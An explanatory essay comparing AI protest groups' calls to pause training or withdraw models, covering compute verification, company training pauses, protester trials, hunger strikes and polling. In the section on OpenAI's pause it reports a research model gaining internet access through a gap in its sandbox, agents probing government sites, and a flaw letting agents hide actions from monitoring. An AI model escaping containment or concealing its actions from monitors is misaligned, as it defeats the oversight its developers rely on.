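Irreversibility, which people usually cite to show that a recall is pointless, is at least as good a reason to act before release. A developer that waits a month can still publish the weights, but it can't take them back once they are out. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That was a modest gain, but after November 4 Moonshot could no longer have made such a change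 to the copies other people held. Anyone with the right data and enough hardware can now try to train the skill back in.

The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to models whose weights are private, because a thief or a careless partner can leak them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

Stopping a model before release is also easier on users, because they have nothing to give up. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026 over safety concerns from internal testing. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, compares this decision to holding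 back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli would slow deployment while the risks remain unaddressed but let research continue, whereas PauseAI would stop training.

### Could anyone enforce a training pause?

A training pause avoids the problem of copies because the weights it forbids don't exist yet. Inspectors would instead have to find large training runs, and the largest are conspicuous. A run of 10^27 FLOP finished in 100 days would need about 290,000 chips, assuming each achieves 40 percent of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as 340,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a site that large, utilities have to supply its power, and very few companies make the chips.

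DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, in a smaller run that used 2,048 chips for about two months. The chips would have drawn perhaps 3 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial sites do. The run took around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would have fallen below the 10^25 FLOP threshold that both campaign groups chose.

Finding a data center also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and that developers keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the recorded training and check whether the results match the snapshots. They would also have to track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Nobody operates such a system at anywhere near the necessary scale.

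Leaving existing models in use makes a pause on training harder to verify. If ChatGPT keeps running, so do the huge clusters that serve it, and inspectors must tell serving from training inside the same buildings. They can recognize conventional training because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, whereas small groups of chips can answer users independently. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from serving because the model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers. Withdrawing the models would leave those clusters idle, making a secret training run easier to notice. This is an advantage of StopAI's approach, though governments could get most of it by sealing off some of the chips.

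Competition between countries is a problem for both a withdrawal and a pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers, then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A pause that only American companies observed would let Chinese developers catch up. An American order to destroy models would be worse in this respect, because it would give up the lead at once and leave Kimi K3.1 Pro among the best models in the world. A pause would at least let each side keep its existing models while the two negotiate.

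### OpenAI's pause and Florida's lawsuit

Companies' pauses so far have been voluntary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced its own pause on Friday, September 25. Florida filed a motion for a court order against the company the following Monday, so the motion doesn't explain the pause, though the two are sometimes linked. OpenAI then cited the pause in its response to the motion.

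OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its latest models, and stopped using them internally with tools, because a research model had gained limited internet access on September 20 through a gap in its protected environment. Liu reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. ChatGPT and the public service for developers kept running as usual. In one way the halt went further than a training pause, because it also restricted what finished models could do inside the company.

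The pause in training lasted six days. OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November, about seven weeks after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor.

The episode shows that a leading developer can stop quickly and restart without losing its business, but also how little outsiders can check. OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards,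 but Reuters reports that neither organization had verified the fixes.

Florida has asked a judge for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The underlying lawsuit relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, along with claims of negligence and public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). If the judge grants the injunction, OpenAI could no longer decide by itself when its safeguards are good enough to develop new models, but the order would bind only OpenAI. Its spokesperson raised a similar objection, saying the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company."

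## Blockades, hunger strikes and public support

StopAI and PauseAI cannot force AI companies to do anything, so both need governments to act. Elected governments are unlikely to restrict a product as widely used as AI without public support. PauseAI tries to win that support with lawful marches and lobbying, while StopAI's members block doors and accept arrest.

### The blockade of OpenAI

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, StopAI members chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. The offices were closed, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The police said the protesters could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain. KTVU's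 *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests.

The group demanded that OpenAI shut down and that the government permanently ban AGI. Closing the company would probably take ChatGPT away from its users. Chaining an office door can't cut off their access, because the model runs in data centers elsewhere.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher at City College of San Francisco, became the first StopAI member to stand trial in the city. In June 2026 a jury found her guilty of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The court sentenced Kaufmyn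 to 14 days in jail, required her to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn explains from jail why she protested. She begins with the fear that AI will kill everyone, but spends longer on harms she attributes to existing systems, including surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. A training pause would leave those systems running. The program introduces her as probably the first person jailed for protesting AI development. However, her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter was held in the same jail the previous December, accused of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. She was more likely the first to serve a sentence for such a protest.

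### The necessity defense

Kaufmyn did not deny blocking the doors. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, the plea that a crime was justified because the defendant was trying to prevent a greater harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a defendant has to prove all of the following:

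- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil
- she had no adequate legal alternative
- her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided
- she actually believed the act was necessary
- a reasonable person would have believed so too
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself

Kaufmyn could probably show that she was sincere. She said before the trial that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. But a danger that far off is unlike the usual emergency, such as a blizzard that forces someone to break into a cabin. She also had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the sidewalk, and it is hard to argue that chaining the doors of a closed office was necessary to prevent any harm.

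On April 30, 2026, a few weeks before the verdict, a California appeals court made the necessity defense harder still to use when it ruled in the case of an animal rights activist who had entered poultry farms. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the court rejected the defense partly because the activists had prepared well in advance, which undermined the claim of an emergency. StopAI's blockade has the same weakness, because the group had announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest.

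Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose rule about deadlines PauseAI cites, testified as an expert witness at Kaufmyn's trial, which suggests the judge allowed some evidence about AI's dangers. But neither the district attorney's release nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence describes his testimony or mentions whether the judge let the jury consider a necessity defense. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. Jurors may have weighed the defense and rejected it, or the Israeli news site may have been interpreting the guilty verdict. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the verdict as a jury's judgment on whether AI threatens humanity, which StopAI had hoped to get.

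Neither of Kaufmyn's co-defendants had stood trial by then. Reichstadter could try a related argument that the appeals court left open. It ruled that the trial judge should have let the animal rights activist tell the jury that he honestly, though wrongly, believed necessity made his trespass legal. This applies only to charges that require a specific intent, such as trespassing to interfere with a business. Before locking OpenAI's doors, Reichstadter said "we have the right of necessity," which is at least some evidence of what he believed. The animal rights activist had more evidence, including opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor.

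The other co-defendant, Sam Kirchner, missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He had disappeared, and nobody in StopAI had seen him again by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened.

The arrests have not ended the blockades. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) describes a demonstration of more than 100 people on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Police handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors. In August, police had removed 13 students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

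### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could wipe out humanity and call for an end to its development. After 30 days without a response from Amodei, Reichstadter felt his body beginning to shut down and ended the strike.

Michaël Trazzi began a parallel strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Sheremet after a little over two. They wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that the company would stop producing new frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Hassabis made no such promise. The demand was close to PauseAI's position, since it concerned future models and depended on rivals stopping too. Reichstadter's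 demand was stricter but also concerned development, and neither strike called for withdrawing models already in use.

A newer strike does make a demand about existing products. On November 23, 2026, Elliot Callender, who is 22, began fasting outside Anthropic's headquarters. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, lists several of Callender's demands:

- stop recursive self-improvement
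- stop training and developing AI
- spend at least 80 percent of the company's cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty
- put a message titled "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product

Meeting the last demand would leave Claude in use, much as a health warning leaves cigarettes on sale. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Callender set eight conditions and promised to stop if any was met. Anthropic could therefore end the strike without withdrawing anything. Callender was still fasting on December 2, the tenth day, when Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) described a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates' warnings and their willingness to take drastic measures.

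### The 3.5 percent rule

StopAI bases its hopes for mass protest on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and every campaign in the original data that drew at least 3.5 percent of the population at its peak succeeded.

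These campaigns aimed to topple a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. StopAI instead wants laws that shut down an industry, preferably in every country at once. A dictator can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, but if an AI company's staff refused to work, a rival at home or abroad could carry on.

In a 2020 paper on the 3.5 percent rule, Chenoweth cautioned that it describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee that a future one will work. Uprisings in Brunei and Bahrain failed despite exceeding the threshold, and most successful movements never reached it. In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. StopAI's press conference at the start of Kaufmyn's trial drew about 20 of its members, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's emailed announcement.

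### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

StopAI could still help PauseAI without becoming popular. A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. A government that won't listen to people who chain doors might find PauseAI reasonable by comparison. But voters might see all AI protesters as the same and reject them together.

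The best experimental evidence for the hopeful view comes from two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022. Across both, 2,772 participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. The researchers varied the radical group's tactics and agenda but kept the description of the moderate group the same. When the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast, identified with it more and supported it more.

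A radical agenda did not produce this effect. If the result carries over to AI, StopAI's blockades, which are a tactic, might make PauseAI look more reasonable, but StopAI's agenda of deleting GPT-4 and everything better would not.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found similar evidence in a 2024 study of real protests. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. It tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more. The overall change was small, though, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so other news that month could explain some of it.

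The effect is likely to be weaker for AI. Friends of the Earth had existed for half a century, and most Britons knew the name. In the experiments, researchers told participants about both groups. Few people know PauseAI, and someone who has heard only of StopAI cannot contrast the two. Both studies also measured support for organizations, and people can like a group without wanting a government to adopt its policy.

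Disruption can also hurt a movement as a whole. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because a group that blocks roads can lose support for itself while gaining some for a more moderate group. StopAI would then make its own demand less likely to succeed and PauseAI's more likely.

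### Threats and violence

StopAI describes itself as nonviolent. Matthew Hall, then its interim leader, repeated this in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) on the day in November 2025 when the three defendants' trial was due to start. The group's blockades fit that description, since sitting in front of a locked door doesn't injure anyone.

On the same day, November 21, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner. StopAI posted the next day that he had assaulted a member and that his statements had made members afraid he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Kirchner said he was no longer part of StopAI. The lockdown, the warrant for his missed hearing and his break with the group are established, but the threats and the assault are allegations, and KQED reports no conviction for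 either. StopAI's post warned the people who might have been in danger, but it also drew attention to a founder's alleged violence just as the group was trying to present a peaceful case in court.

After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, both StopAI and PauseAI had to answer questions about violence in their movement. This hurts PauseAI, which allows only lawful protest. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US could say that she had thrown StopAI's founders out, but having to say so takes up interview time she might have used to argue for a pause. It is not known how much public support PauseAI has lost as a result. The evidence of harm consists of incidents and awkward questions, and the evidence of benefit comes from controlled experiments on other topics, so neither is a good basis for telling StopAI to continue or stop.

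### What the polls measure

Polls regularly find that Americans want AI to slow down. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. Someone can hold that opinion about the speed of development while using ChatGPT every day and wanting to keep it.

The polls that StopAI cites date from 2023, when most people had known about chatbots for less than a year. In July of that year, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that 72 percent of American voters preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. In September it found that 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. An April 2023 survey of 2,444 adults by Rethink Priorities, a research group, found lower support for a pause, with 51 percent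 in favor and 25 percent against. Around the same time, YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support using different wordings, so wording probably shifts the result by several points.

More recent polls cover stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The match with AP-NORC's figure is a coincidence, since the two questions were about different things. A September 2026 poll reported 68 percent support for an AI bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, but that figure doesn't measure support for any single provision.

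| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on AI development | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72% slower, 8% faster |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | Regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% for |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | 64% want none until proven safe, or none ever |
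| September 2026 poll | The Sanders-Casar bill | 68% for |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits suing to freeze new models, publicized another poll under the headline "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately." The headline could describe support for either campaign group, because "stopped" might mean that companies should train no more models or that they should also switch off the chatbots people already use.

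None of these figures separately measures support for shutting down chatbots that people already use, let alone for deleting their weights. Support for slowing or pausing development is a poor proxy, because a pause takes nothing away from current users. The protests after GPT-4o's removal in 2025 suggest that some users would object strongly, though people who complain online are a poor sample of the public. A pollster could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking the same people separately about halting new training, ending access to current models and destroying them, and telling them which services they would lose in each case.
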